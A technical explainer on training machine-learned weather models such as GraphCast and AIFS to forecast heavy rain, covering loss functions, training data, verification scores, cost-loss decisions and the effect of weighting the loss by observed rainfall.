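# Training forecasts to catch rare heavy rain: weighted losses, rescaled targets, and their cost in false alarms, calibration and overall error

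## Why ordinary training misses heavy rain

Machine-learned weather models forecast with a neural network trained on decades of past weather, instead of solving equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture as conventional models do. They need far less computing power to run, and weather services already use them. The Korea Meteorological Administration has run three, including GraphCast, since 2024 (Shin, Choi and Park, *Operational Application and Performance Evaluation of AI-based Weather Prediction Models*, 2026). Developers train such a model by having it forecast past weather repeatedly. A formula called the loss turns the gap between forecast and observation into a number, and training adjusts the network to reduce that number. For rainfall, the loss is usually squared error, averaged over all places and times. Models trained on it forecast too little heavy rain. One family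 of remedies makes heavy rain count for more during training, and judging those remedies requires knowing what the models forecast in place of heavy rain.

*What an Accurate Rainfall Forecast Can Still Miss* (Breeze in Busan, 2026) describes a study by Hong and colleagues (2026) in *Theoretical and Applied Climatology*. The study compared an older version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's global model, with 549 rain gauges on ten very wet days in South Korea in the summer of 2020. GraphCast missed 24-hour peaks above 100 mm on eight of the ten days. Yet it matched the broad pattern of rain better than the Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), a conventional physical model, at a similar grid spacing. The median spatial correlation with the gauges was about 0.54 for GraphCast and 0.46 for WRF.

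Much of the missing rain was in the mountains. Gauges in and around the Sobaek range recorded about 20 mm more per day than gauges in a comparison region at similar latitudes. GraphCast produced about 8 mm of that difference, while WRF produced about 14 mm on a 27 km grid and 18 mm on a 3 km grid. GraphCast brought only about 3% less moisture towards the peninsula than WRF, so moisture supply does not explain the gap. Grid spacing does not explain all of it either. With every run put on a common 27 km grid, the finer WRF runs still gave 64 to 88% of the observed mountain effect, against roughly 42% for GraphCast. The comparison is imperfect because the WRF figures average 27 versions of the model's physics, while the GraphCast figure comes from one run, and the WRF runs started earlier.

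Other tests also show too little heavy rain in forecasts, and too much light rain. *Improving Post-Processing for Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Deep Learning* (Lee, Yang and Kim, 2025) compared GraphCast with radar over Korea in the summer of 2024. GraphCast forecast 1 mm in six hours too often, 10 mm about as often as it occurred, and 25 mm too seldom. At 50 mm it was the worst of six models. In India's 2022 monsoon, all the AI models covered by *MAUSAM* (2025) forecast too few days above 50 mm and too many with light or moderate rain. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), reports that AIFS forecasts slightly too much rain below 1 mm and markedly too little above 10 mm. It attributes the shortage above 10 mm to smoothing by the loss together with a coarse grid.

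### What squared error rewards

Most hours in most places are dry, rainfall amounts can't be negative, and a few are very large. Squared error, the near-universal choice for training rainfall models, implicitly assumes that the spread of possible amounts is the same in wet and dry conditions. If it were, the variance of rainfall would follow the mean raised to the power 0. Hunt (2025), in *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!*, estimated a power of 1.18 for five-minute totals at a gauge in Reading, England, and between about 1.57 and 1.85 for daily totals across several datasets. The range of possible amounts is therefore much wider where more rain is likely.

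Its effect on a forecast follows from one line of algebra. Let *Y* be the rain that follows a given set of inputs and *x* the single amount that the model forecasts. Then

E[(*Y* − *x*)²] = Var(*Y*) + (*x* − E[*Y*])².

The first term on the right is the spread of the possible outcomes, which no choice of *x* can change. The second is zero only when *x* equals the conditional mean E[*Y*], which is the average of all possible outcomes given the model's inputs. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects this property to AI models producing smooth fields and too few extremes.

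The algebra holds for any distribution, so a model with unlimited data would still learn the mean even though rain doesn't follow a bell curve. Hunt blames this mismatch, which can make a model learn the mean less efficiently from limited data. But the loss Hunt proposes instead, the Tweedie deviance, has the same mean as its best forecast. The more basic problem is that the mean is far from the amounts of rain that cause floods.

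Suppose that, given the inputs, a day will bring 0 mm with probability 0.90, 10 mm with probability 0.08 and 50 mm with probability 0.02. The mean is 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.8 mm. Four candidate forecasts have these expected errors:

| Forecast | Expected squared error (mm²) | Expected absolute error (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 58.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.8 mm | 54.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 mm | 122.0 | 9.8 |
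| 50 mm | 2,378.0 | 48.2 |

Minimising squared error gives a forecast of 1.8 mm, an amount that never falls. This is correct as a mean, since a thousand such days bring 1,800 mm in total, but it is useless as a warning because it predicts drizzle and gives no sign of the one-in-fifty chance of 50 mm. Training with squared error therefore produces a mean by default, even when the forecaster needs a warning.

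The example also reproduces the pattern in Korea and India. A model that forecasts 1.8 mm every day always exceeds a 1 mm threshold, although rain falls on only one day in ten, and it never reaches 10 mm. On the twenty days in a thousand when 50 mm falls, this forecast is 48.2 mm too low, even though it is the correct mean. A correct forecast of the mean will be too dry on days chosen because they turned out very wet, so some of GraphCast's shortfall on the ten Korean days comes from how the researchers chose them.

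Absolute error, the other common loss, makes the problem worse. Its best forecast is the median, or middle value, which is 0 mm in the example. *TaiJi* (2026), which describes a system that combines machine-learned and physical forecasts, reports that the median of real rainfall is also well below the mean, because the data have many zeros and a long tail. The first version of that system was trained on absolute error, and the further ahead it forecast, the less often it predicted heavy rain.

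Much of the uncertainty about heavy rain is about where it will fall. A storm may be certain to form but equally likely to drop its 50 mm on any one of fifty grid cells. Each cell then has a 0.02 chance of 50 mm, so the forecast with the lowest expected squared error puts 1 mm in every cell, which keeps the total right but removes the peak. Forecasting 50 mm in a single cell usually gives a larger error than forecasting no rain. If the storm hits a neighbouring cell instead, the forecast is 50 mm too high in one cell and 50 mm too low in the other, for a total squared error of 5,000, compared with 2,500 for a forecast of no rain anywhere. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

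The penalty for misplacing a weather feature grows quickly as the feature gets smaller. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) treats a feature as a wave of amplitude *A* that the forecast shifts by an angle Δθ across the globe. The mean squared error is then *A*²[1 − cos(ℓΔθ)], where ℓ is roughly the number of waves that fit around the Earth. Leaving the wave out gives an error of *A*²/2. For a planetary wave with ℓ = 5, a 50 km shift gives an error of less than a thousandth of *A*², so keeping the wave is much better than omitting it. For a cluster of thunderstorms with ℓ = 200, the wavelength is about 200 km, so the same shift moves the wave by a quarter of its length and gives an error of *A*², twice that of omission. Training on squared error therefore preserves the large pattern and flattens the storms inside it, which matches what GraphCast did over Korea.

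A single run of a physical model simulates one possible course of the weather rather than an average of many, so its rainfall peaks keep their full intensity but may be in the wrong place.

### What the training data add

Averaging over outcomes cannot explain a shortfall in seasonal rainfall, because conditional means add up to the right total over a whole season, just as 1.8 mm a day does in the example. *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) finds such a shortfall, which needs another explanation. Over the mountains of the Western Ghats, GraphCast's peak in average June-to-September rainfall for 2021 to 2024 was 15 to 20% below satellite estimates in forecasts made one day ahead, and 25 to 30% below in those made three days ahead. The broad pattern was again good, with spatial correlations from 0.79 to 0.91.

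Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026), in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, attribute the problem to both the loss function, which smooths forecasts, and the training data. Most global AI models train on ERA5, an ECMWF reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. The rain in ERA5 comes from that model's approximations of cloud and convection, which produce too much drizzle and too few downpours. Across the islands and seas around Indonesia, the 99th percentile of rainfall in ERA5 is less than half of that in IMERG, a NASA satellite product, and a network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would have the same shortfall.

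To isolate the effect of the data, Schmitt and colleagues retrained a version of AIFS on IMERG rainfall and called the result Laxmi. They kept the network design and the loss, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). CRPS compares an ensemble of alternative forecasts with what happened, and it already limits smoothing. Daily totals above 50 mm appeared in Laxmi's forecasts 68% as often as in the satellite record, compared with about 30% for the version trained on ERA5. For totals above 100 mm, the figure was 38% for Laxmi and 4% for an older AIFS trained on ERA5 with squared error. These percentages compare frequencies over the globe, pooled over forecasts up to 15 days ahead, and do not measure how many particular downpours the models got right.

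The increase from 30 to 68% is good evidence that the training data matter, although IMERG was both Laxmi's training target and the reference used to evaluate it, and it has errors of its own. Even with a better loss and better data, Laxmi produced less than two-fifths of the observed days above 100 mm and none above 300 mm. ECMWF's physical model, the IFS, has no training loss, yet it reached only 17% above 100 mm. It did keep about 10% of the observed frequency above 300 mm. Weighting the loss towards heavy rain addresses only one of the two causes, because a model trained on ERA5 still learns heavy rain as ERA5 represents it.

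### How forecasters score heavy rain

To score forecasts of heavy rain, forecasters first define an event, normally rainfall at or above a threshold that varies with the purpose. Lee and colleagues call 50 mm in six hours intense. Forecasts for the next few hours often use radar reflectivity, and *Deep learning for precipitation nowcasting* (An, Oh and colleagues, 2024) lists 50 dBZ and above as heavy, which is about 49 mm per hour by a standard conversion. Results for different thresholds are hard to compare because rarer events are harder to forecast.

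Once the event is fixed, every case falls into one of four boxes. Take 1,000 days, of which 20 bring 50 mm, and a model with better inputs than the one in the example, so that it can tell some of the dangerous days from the rest:

| | 50 mm observed | 50 mm not observed |
|---|---|---|
| **50 mm forecast** | 12 hits | 12 false alarms |
| **50 mm not forecast** | 8 misses | 968 correct negatives |

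This model is right on 980 days out of 1,000. So is a model that never forecasts 50 mm. Because correct negatives swamp everything else when events are rare, the usual measures leave them out:

| Measure | Definition | Model with better inputs | Constant 1.8 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 12/20 = 0.60 | 0 |
| False alarm ratio | false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 12/24 = 0.50 | undefined |
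| Frequency bias | (hits + false alarms) ÷ (hits + misses) | 24/20 = 1.2 | 0 |
| Critical success index (CSI) | hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) | 12/32 = 0.375 | 0 |

The hit rate is also called the probability of detection. A frequency bias of 1 means that the model forecast the event as often as it happened, but not necessarily on the right days. Twenty warnings on twenty wrong days give a bias of 1 and a CSI of 0. Frequency bias equals the hit rate divided by (1 − false alarm ratio), and the hit rate and false alarm ratio also determine the CSI. Readers can therefore calculate all four measures from any two of hit rate, false alarm ratio and frequency bias, unless the hit rate is zero. Some papers call the false alarm ratio the "false alarm rate", but the rate is properly the number of false alarms divided by the number of days without the event, here 12/980, or about 0.01.

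Scoring cell by cell brings back the double penalty, because a storm one cell out of place counts as a miss and a false alarm. The fractions skill score (FSS), which Hunt lists among the common measures for gridded rain, forgives small displacements. For every window of a chosen size it compares the share of cells above the threshold in the forecast, *f*, with the share in the observations, *o*:

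FSS = 1 − Σ(*f* − *o*)² ÷ (Σ*f*² + Σ*o*²).

A perfect FSS is 1. If a storm fills one cell in a long row and the forecast places it one cell to the east, the FSS is 0 with one-cell windows and 0.67 with three-cell windows.

Two further properties describe the forecast values before a threshold turns them into yes-or-no forecasts. Discrimination is how well a forecast ranks events above non-events. Suppose a model forecasts 8 and 3 mm on two days that bring at least 50 mm of rain, and 5, 1 and 0 mm on three days that bring less. Of the six possible pairs of an event day with a non-event day, the model ranks five correctly, a score of 0.83. Its hit rate at 50 mm is still zero, because every forecast is far too low. Multiplying all five forecasts by ten would raise the hit rate to 0.5 without changing the ranking.

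Forecasts are calibrated when they match, on average, what happens. If 200 forecasts each give a 10% chance of 50 mm of rain, that much should fall in about 20 cases; if it falls in 40, the probabilities are too low. A forecast of an amount is calibrated as a mean if the days on which the model forecasts 1.8 mm get 1.8 mm on average.

Biegert and colleagues split the average score into uncertainty minus discrimination plus miscalibration. In the three-outcome example, the uncertainty is the variance of the rain, 54.8. A constant forecast of 1.8 mm has no discrimination and no miscalibration, so its squared error is 54.8. A constant forecast of 0 mm adds 3.2 of miscalibration and scores 58. The 1.8 mm forecast is therefore perfectly calibrated as a mean, even though its frequency bias at 50 mm is zero. This means a frequency bias below 1 does not by itself prove that a model has failed at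 its training objective.

Schmitt and colleagues also evaluated Laxmi on matched events rather than global frequencies, using ten storms that struck India in 2024 and 2025. They counted a warning wherever at least 15 of 50 ensemble members exceeded the threshold. Laxmi had the highest hit rate and CSI of the three models compared, with a competitive false alarm ratio, so the additional heavy rain it forecast tended to be in the right places. One day ahead, the root-mean-square error of its ensemble average was also 8.7% lower than that of the version trained on ERA5. At 250 mm the advantage disappeared, and Laxmi and the physical IFS each gave the best probability forecast for five of the ten storms.

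Biegert and colleagues found a different pattern of strengths in forecasts of record heat, cold and wind during 2022. Three AI models, including GraphCast, forecast records too rarely, so misses dominated their scores. ECMWF's physical model forecast records more often, and false alarms dominated its scores. The scores differed mainly because of miscalibration, and less because of discrimination. The balance may well be different for rain, which the test did not include and whose peaks are more local than those of temperature. Where miscalibration does dominate, a forecaster could gain much of the improvement by rescaling the finished forecasts, without retraining the model.

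## Deciding what the forecast should state

Before changing the loss, a developer has to decide what the model's output should mean, which depends on who will use it. A reservoir operator needs the average amount of rain. An engineer reserving storage for tomorrow's runoff needs a quantile, an amount that the rain has only a chosen small probability of exceeding. A road crew deciding whether to close an underpass needs a yes or no. A weather service does best to give a probability, because its users have different things at stake.

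Each of these outputs has its own loss. The table uses the example day with a 90% chance of no rain, an 8% chance of 10 mm and a 2% chance of 50 mm.

| What the forecast states | Loss that produces it | Best forecast for the example day |
|---|---|---|
| Mean amount | Squared error | 1.8 mm |
| Median amount | Absolute error | 0 mm |
| Quantile at level τ | Quantile loss: τ for each mm too low, 1 − τ for each mm too high | 10 mm at τ = 0.95, 50 mm at τ = 0.99 |
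| Probability of 50 mm | Squared error on an outcome coded 1 or 0 | 0.02 |
| Yes-or-no warning of 50 mm | A fixed penalty for each miss and another for each false alarm | Yes, if a miss costs more than 49 times as much as a false alarm |

Squared error appears twice because the average of an outcome coded 1 or 0 is the probability of a 1. Forecasters call squared error on such an outcome the Brier score. The amounts in the last column run from 0 to 50 mm, and each is correct for its purpose.

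Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that which forecaster ranks best can depend on the score. He simulates 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compares three forecasters. One knows the process and states each day's true mean, another always states 5, and the third always states 0.05. Under squared error the informed forecaster does best, with 5.07 against 22.73 for the constant 5 and 7.61 for the constant 0.05. Under absolute error the constant 0.05 narrowly beats the informed forecaster, 0.96 against 0.97, because the best forecast is then the median, which is less than half the mean. If the error is divided by the forecast, the constant 5 does best. Gneiting concludes that whoever commissions a forecast must either disclose the score beforehand or ask for a named quantity, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

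### When a warning is worth its cost

For a yes-or-no decision, the user's costs determine the right cutoff. Suppose protection costs *C* whether or not the event happens and prevents all damage, while an unprotected event costs *L*, which is more than *C*. If the event has probability *p*, a user who protects pays *C*, and a user who does not pays *pL* on average. Protection is the cheaper choice when *pL* > *C*, that is, when

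*p* > *C*/*L*.

With *C* = 1 and *L* = 21, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A false alarm wastes 1, and a miss wastes 20 because the user loses 21 when protection would have cost 1. The user therefore breaks even at twenty false alarms per hit. Over 100 days, each with a 10% chance of the event, protecting every day costs 100, while never protecting costs 10 × 21 = 210 on average. The user is right to protect on all 100 days, even though about 90 of the warnings will be false.

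Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Responding to a cry costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10. A wolf costs it $600 by taking three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the probability of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his cries could be false.

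Real warnings show how much the user's costs matter. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, compare two sets of daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales over two years. One comes from an automated system, and meteorologists edit the other by hand. Both turn into a warning when the forecast probability exceeds 25%. Adding together the paper's two warning categories gives the results for more than 50 mm, which fell in 524 of 78,713 cases:

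| | Automated | Edited by meteorologists |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 228 | 346 |
| Misses | 296 | 178 |
| False alarms | 205 | 531 |
| False alarm ratio | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| CSI | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Wasted cost if a miss wastes 1 | 501 | 709 |
| Wasted cost if a miss wastes 20 | 6,125 | 4,091 |

The last two rows assign each false alarm a cost of 1. The two systems have nearly the same CSI, but their costs differ. The meteorologists' warnings are the better choice for anyone who loses more than about 2.8 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm.

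The usual warning scores cannot replace this calculation. As Taggart and colleagues point out, always warning gives the best hit rate and never warning gives the best false alarm ratio. To maximise the CSI, a forecaster should warn when the probability exceeds *h*/(2*h* + *m* + *f*), where *h*, *m* and *f* are the hits, misses and false alarms so far. That cutoff equals CSI/(1 + CSI), so maximising the CSI means treating a miss as 1/CSI times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio depends on how good the forecasts are, not on the user's losses.

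The same costs also determine a quantile. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) shows that acting when the probability reaches *C*/*L* is the same as acting when the quantile at level 1 − *C*/*L* reaches the event threshold. For *C*/*L* = 1/21 the level is 0.952, and on the example day that quantile is 10 mm. The user should therefore protect against 10 mm but not against 50 mm. The probabilities lead to the same decisions, since 10% is above 1/21 and 2% is below it. When protection is bought in amounts, such as millimetres of storage, each unneeded millimetre wastes *C* and each missing one wastes *L* − *C*. Dividing these by *L* gives the quantile loss in the first table, so this user can work out the training loss from *C* and *L*.

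This assumes the probabilities are calibrated. If the event happens after only 3% of the forecasts that give it a 10% chance, a user with a 4.8% cutoff loses money by acting on them. Weighted training can distort probabilities in this way, and the developer then has to correct them.

A yes-or-no forecast applies the same cutoff to every user. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, compared ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast with its ensemble for rain above 5 mm in a day over Europe in summer 2014. Users with low or high cost-loss ratios would have done better to ignore the single forecast and decide from the long-run frequency of such rain. The ensemble, which gives probabilities, was more valuable than the single forecast at every ratio. They also show that a skill score based on the CRPS averages this value over all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1 and over all rainfall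 thresholds, weighted by how often rain exceeds them. Training on CRPS is therefore a compromise between users that gives little weight to rarely exceeded thresholds and to ratios as low as 4.8%.

*MW-Nowcast* (2026), which describes an ensemble system for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, reports the value for each ratio separately, using whichever available probability cutoff gives the highest value. This is the value a user could get with a well-chosen cutoff, and it may be higher than the value of acting at *C*/*L*. The size of the ensemble also matters, because the probability is the share of members above the threshold. With ten members, the probability can be 0% or 10% but nothing in between, which is too coarse for a cutoff of 4.8%.

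Two complications move the best cutoff away from *C*/*L*, in opposite directions. One is that people may stop responding after too many false alarms, which raises the best cutoff. In one version of Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who respond equals the warning cutoff, and all forecast probabilities are equally common. If protection is very cheap, the best cutoff is then about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. But the response curve is an assumption, and the higher cutoff saved less than 5% for rare events and users who are very intolerant of false alarms.

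A user who worries more about a ruinous total cost than a high average cost should instead accept extra false alarms. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the example of a 30-day month with a 1-in-30 daily chance of the event and *C*/*L* = 0.1. The average cost is lowest when the system warns on 8% of the days without an event, but the total cost of a very bad month is lowest when it warns on 23% of them.

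### Training on the warning threshold itself

A developer who knows the warning threshold can train a model on it directly. Ayzel and Heistermann (2025), in *Training of AI-based nowcasting models for rainfall early warning*, tried this for nowcasting, or forecasting minutes to hours ahead, usually from recent radar images. They took 19,613 heavy-rain events from a German catalogue, all of them most extreme over six hours or less. For each event, they extracted gauge-adjusted radar data on a 256 by 256 grid of 1 km cells. They trained on events from 2001 to 2015, validated on events from 2016 to 2018, and tested on events from 2019 and 2020.

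Ayzel and Heistermann's regression model, RainNet2024, forecasts rainfall intensity five minutes ahead and is trained on squared error. To cover an hour, it takes its own forecasts as input for the next step. The alternative, RainNet2024-S, uses the same network design but gives each cell a confidence between 0 and 1 that the next hour's total will reach a threshold. They trained a separate version for each of seven thresholds: 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 40 mm. Germany's weather service issues warnings at 15, 25 and 40 mm.

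RainNet2024-S trains on the Jaccard loss. With *y* = 1 in cells where rain reached the threshold, *y* = 0 elsewhere, and *c* for the model's confidence, the loss is

1 − Σ*yc* ÷ (Σ*y* + Σ*c* − Σ*yc*).

When every confidence is exactly 0 or 1, the fraction is the CSI, so the model trains on a smooth version of the score that later judges it. The test results for five of the thresholds, with the regression model first in each pair, were:

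| Threshold (mm in an hour) | CSI | Hit rate | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.340 / 0.402 | 0.487 / 0.551 | 0.446 / 0.398 |
| 10 | 0.182 / 0.246 | 0.261 / 0.372 | 0.535 / 0.548 |
| 15 | 0.094 / 0.160 | 0.131 / 0.271 | 0.601 / 0.660 |
| 25 | 0.016 / 0.076 | 0.023 / 0.144 | 0.694 / 0.775 |
| 40 | 0.001 / 0.021 | 0.004 / 0.096 | 0.858 / 0.951 |

The supplement by Ayzel and Heistermann defines the last column as a false alarm rate, but the numbers fit the CSI only if they are false alarm ratios.

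At 5 mm the threshold-trained model, RainNet2024-S, found more of the heavy rain and had a lower false alarm ratio. From 10 mm upwards it still found more, but its false alarm ratio was higher. At 15 mm the hit rate doubled while the false alarm ratio rose from 0.60 to 0.66, a good trade for anyone whose protection is cheap. At 40 mm only 4.9% of its warnings were correct, so a user with *C*/*L* = 1/21 would barely break even. Assuming that the current rain would continue caught more of the 40 mm cases, 13% against 9.6%, but with a higher false alarm ratio. The model's CSI advantage over the next-best method was 0.06 to 0.07 up to 20 mm, then shrank to 0.009 at 40 mm. It also had the higher FSS at every threshold and window size shown, so its lead did not depend on placing the rain exactly.

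The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the loss, because RainNet2024-S differed from the regression model in several other ways. It had a different kind of output and forecast an hourly total instead of five-minute steps. Each version of it also trained only on times when rain reached that version's threshold, while the regression model trained on everything from 5 mm upwards. The regression model forecast 15 mm only about a third as often as it occurred, so a lower cutoff on its output might have recovered some of the missing hits.

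Training on the CSI also makes the cutoff hard to adjust afterwards. The confidences tend to cluster near 0 and 1 and need not match observed frequencies, so Ayzel and Heistermann kept the default cutoff of 0.5. A user who wants more warnings gains little by lowering it. Users did not choose how heavily misses count relative to false alarms. By the 1/CSI rule, the scores imply that a miss counts about 2.5 times as much as a false alarm at 5 mm and nearly 48 times as much at 40 mm.

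A referee raised the more serious problem that the catalogue contains only events with heavy rain, so the test leaves out false alarms at times when no heavy rain fell. Ayzel and Heistermann, in *Response to both referees*, replied that most cells in the test data stay below the threshold anyway. Only 4.27% reach 5 mm, and 0.01% reach 40 mm. This partly answers the objection, because the test does count false alarms near a real storm. But it includes no days of ordinary showers that a model might wrongly forecast as a cloudburst. In daily use the false alarm ratios would probably be higher, which would push the 40 mm warnings below break-even for the user with the 4.8% cutoff.

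### The forecaster's dilemma

Choosing test cases by their outcome can even reverse a ranking of forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) starts from the fact that the public judges forecasts mostly after disasters. If only disasters are scored, a forecaster who always predicts one never misses, and the false alarms aren't counted. Forecasters then have to choose between saying what they believe and scoring well.

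Over all days like the example day, a constant forecast of 50 mm has a far larger squared error than a forecast of the mean, 1.8 mm. If the evaluation keeps only the days on which 50 mm fell, the 50 mm forecast has no error. More generally, Biegert and colleagues note that the forecast with the lowest squared error on cases above a threshold *t* is E[*Y* | *Y* > *t*], however unlikely *Y* is to exceed *t*. If the evaluation keeps every day with at least 10 mm, the best constant forecast is 18 mm, ten times the true mean.

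Lerch and colleagues show that the problem also affects forecasters with real skill. In their simulation the outcome *Y* is a signal μ plus noise. The signal has variance 1/3 and the noise 2/3, so even perfect knowledge of μ explains only a third of the variation. They score three forecasts on 10,000 cases, then again on only the cases where *Y* exceeds 1.64, roughly the largest 5%:

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% |
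|---|---|---|
| Perfect: μ | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed: always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist: μ + 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist has the same information as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Its error is ten times as large over all cases, but smaller on the extreme ones. The largest 5% of outcomes average about 2.06. The signal in those cases averages only a third of that, about 0.69, and the rest is chance. The perfect forecast is therefore about 1.4 too low on average, while the extremist's is about 1.1 too high. This reversal happens only when predictability is weak. If the signal explains most of the variation, the perfect forecast is also more accurate on the extreme cases. Local heavy rain is hard to predict, so rainfall forecasts are prone to this problem.

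Biegert and colleagues found that the ranking of models in real forecasts of record heat, cold and wind depended on the score. When scored only where a record occurred, ECMWF's physical model generally beat all three AI models. Under a version of squared error that stresses extremes but also counts false alarms, it was the worst of the four at longer lead times. For heat records, the physical model missed 47% of events and 65% of its predicted records were false alarms, while the AI model Aurora missed 73% and 29% of its predicted records were false alarms. By these figures, the physical model's yes-or-no forecasts suit users who lose more than about 3.3 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm, and Aurora's suit the rest. The second score also builds in a preference, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome lie equally far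 on either side of the threshold.

An evaluator can avoid the dilemma by grouping cases by what the model forecast. For example, they can take all the days on which a model forecast 50 mm and check how much rain fell, a test that a calibrated forecast passes and an exaggerated one fails. Testing on a whole period also avoids the problem if the score counts false alarms. Loveday and Hertneky (2025) did this in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, which compared GraphCast with a high-resolution physical model in the United States. They used 973 midnight runs from January 2022 to August 2024, without picking out individual storms.

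### What to fix before training

The developer should write down the event threshold, the test period and the main score before training starts. The test period should include dry days and ordinary showers. The right score depends on the use:

- For water totals, squared error over all cases.
- For an amount of protection, the quantile loss at level 1 − *C*/*L*.
- For one user with known costs, the average expense over all cases when that user acts at *C*/*L*.
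- For many users, or for costs that nobody knows yet, the Brier score at each warning threshold or the CRPS for the whole distribution, together with a check of calibration. Some versions of the CRPS stress heavy rain without rewarding exaggeration.

A probability is the safest choice when the costs are uncertain, because users can apply their own cutoffs later without retraining the model.

Hit rate, false alarm ratio and frequency bias belong in the results because readers need them to work out their own costs, but they make poor targets. For its fire weather warnings, Australia's Bureau of Meteorology sets yearly targets of a hit rate of at least 0.7 and a false alarm ratio of at most 0.4. Taggart and colleagues consider a forecaster who, late in the year, has a hit rate comfortably above the target but a false alarm ratio that is still too high. The forecaster's best way to meet both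 targets is to warn only when a dangerous day is almost certain for the rest of the year.

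## Weighting the loss by observed rainfall

A developer who wants a model to forecast more heavy rain can multiply each case's error by a weight that grows with the observed rainfall. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Precipitation Nowcasting: A Benchmark and A New Model*, did this for nowcasts from radar images around Hong Kong. Their weights rise in five steps:

| Observed rate (mm per hour) | Share of pixels | Weight | Resulting share of total weight |
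|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 94.63% | 1 | 72.6% |
| 2 to 5 | 2.46% | 2 | 3.8% |
| 5 to 10 | 1.35% | 5 | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 | 1.14% | 10 | 8.7% |
| 30 or more | 0.42% | 30 | 9.7% |

Fewer than one pixel in 200 has a rainfall rate of 30 mm per hour or more, but these pixels receive almost a tenth of the total weight.

### What a weighted loss makes the model forecast

Gneiting proved a general theorem about such weights. Let *S*(*x*, *y*) be the ordinary loss for a forecast *x* and an outcome *y*, and let *f* be the probability density of the outcomes that could follow a given set of inputs. The weight *w*(*y*) is never negative and depends only on the outcome. The expected weighted loss is then

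E[*w*(*Y*)*S*(*x*, *Y*)] = ∫ *S*(*x*, *y*) *w*(*y*) *f*(*y*) d*y* = E[*w*(*Y*)] × ∫ *S*(*x*, *y*) *g*(*y*) d*y*,

where *g*(*y*) = *w*(*y*)*f*(*y*) ÷ E[*w*(*Y*)].

Dividing by E[*w*(*Y*)] makes *g* integrate to 1, so *g* is also a probability density. The factor E[*w*(*Y*)] in front of the last integral doesn't depend on *x*, so it doesn't affect which forecast is best. Minimising the weighted loss is therefore the same as minimising the ordinary loss with outcomes drawn from *g* instead of *f*. If the mean of *f* minimises the ordinary loss, the mean of *g* minimises the weighted loss, and the same holds for medians.

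This is Theorem 2.7 in the preprint and Theorem 5 in the 2011 journal version. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) extends it under the name "realization weighting".

For squared error, the answer also follows from setting the derivative of E[*w*(*Y*)(*x* − *Y*)²] to zero:

*x* = E[*w*(*Y*)*Y*] ÷ E[*w*(*Y*)].

Shi and colleagues designed their weights for hourly rates, so applying them to the daily totals of the example day is only an illustration, but the arithmetic is the same:

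| Outcome | True probability | Weight | Probability × weight | Probability under *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 10 mm | 0.08 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 50 mm | 0.02 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 2.30 | 1.00 |

The best forecast is (0.80 × 10 + 0.60 × 50) ÷ 2.30, or about 16.5 mm, up from 1.8 mm. The inputs and the true chance of a downpour are the same, but the model now predicts the mean of a distribution in which 50 mm falls on one day in four instead of one day in fifty.

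Across 1,000 such days, the weighted forecast always reaches 10 mm and the unweighted one never does, so the hit rate at 10 mm rises from 0 to 1. With 100 hits and 900 false alarms, the weighted forecast has a false alarm ratio of 0.90, a frequency bias of 10 and a CSI of 0.10, up from 0. The weighted forecasts total about 16,500 mm, although only 1,800 mm falls, and the ordinary squared error rises from 54.8 to 271.5. The scores at 50 mm don't improve, because neither forecast gets that high.

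The weighted squared error, meanwhile, falls by about a third, from 1,451 to 952, so testing with the training weights would make the exaggerated forecast look like an improvement. Shi and colleagues used their weighted errors for both training and testing, although they also reported the CSI at five thresholds.

### Which forecasts move, and by how much

A different way of writing the optimum shows where the shift comes from:

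E[*wY*] ÷ E[*w*] = E[*Y*] + Cov(*w*, *Y*) ÷ E[*w*].

The covariance measures how much the weight and the rain vary together among the possible outcomes. If the weight never falls as rain increases, the covariance can't be negative, so weighting never lowers the best forecast. The covariance is zero when the outcome is certain, so a day that is sure to bring 10 mm gets a forecast of 10 mm with or without weights. Weighting raises the example day's forecast from 1.8 to 16.5 mm, which puts it above the forecast for the certain day. Weighting can therefore change which of two days has the higher forecast, even when the model has learned nothing new. If days differ only in their chance of one particular heavy amount, their order stays the same.

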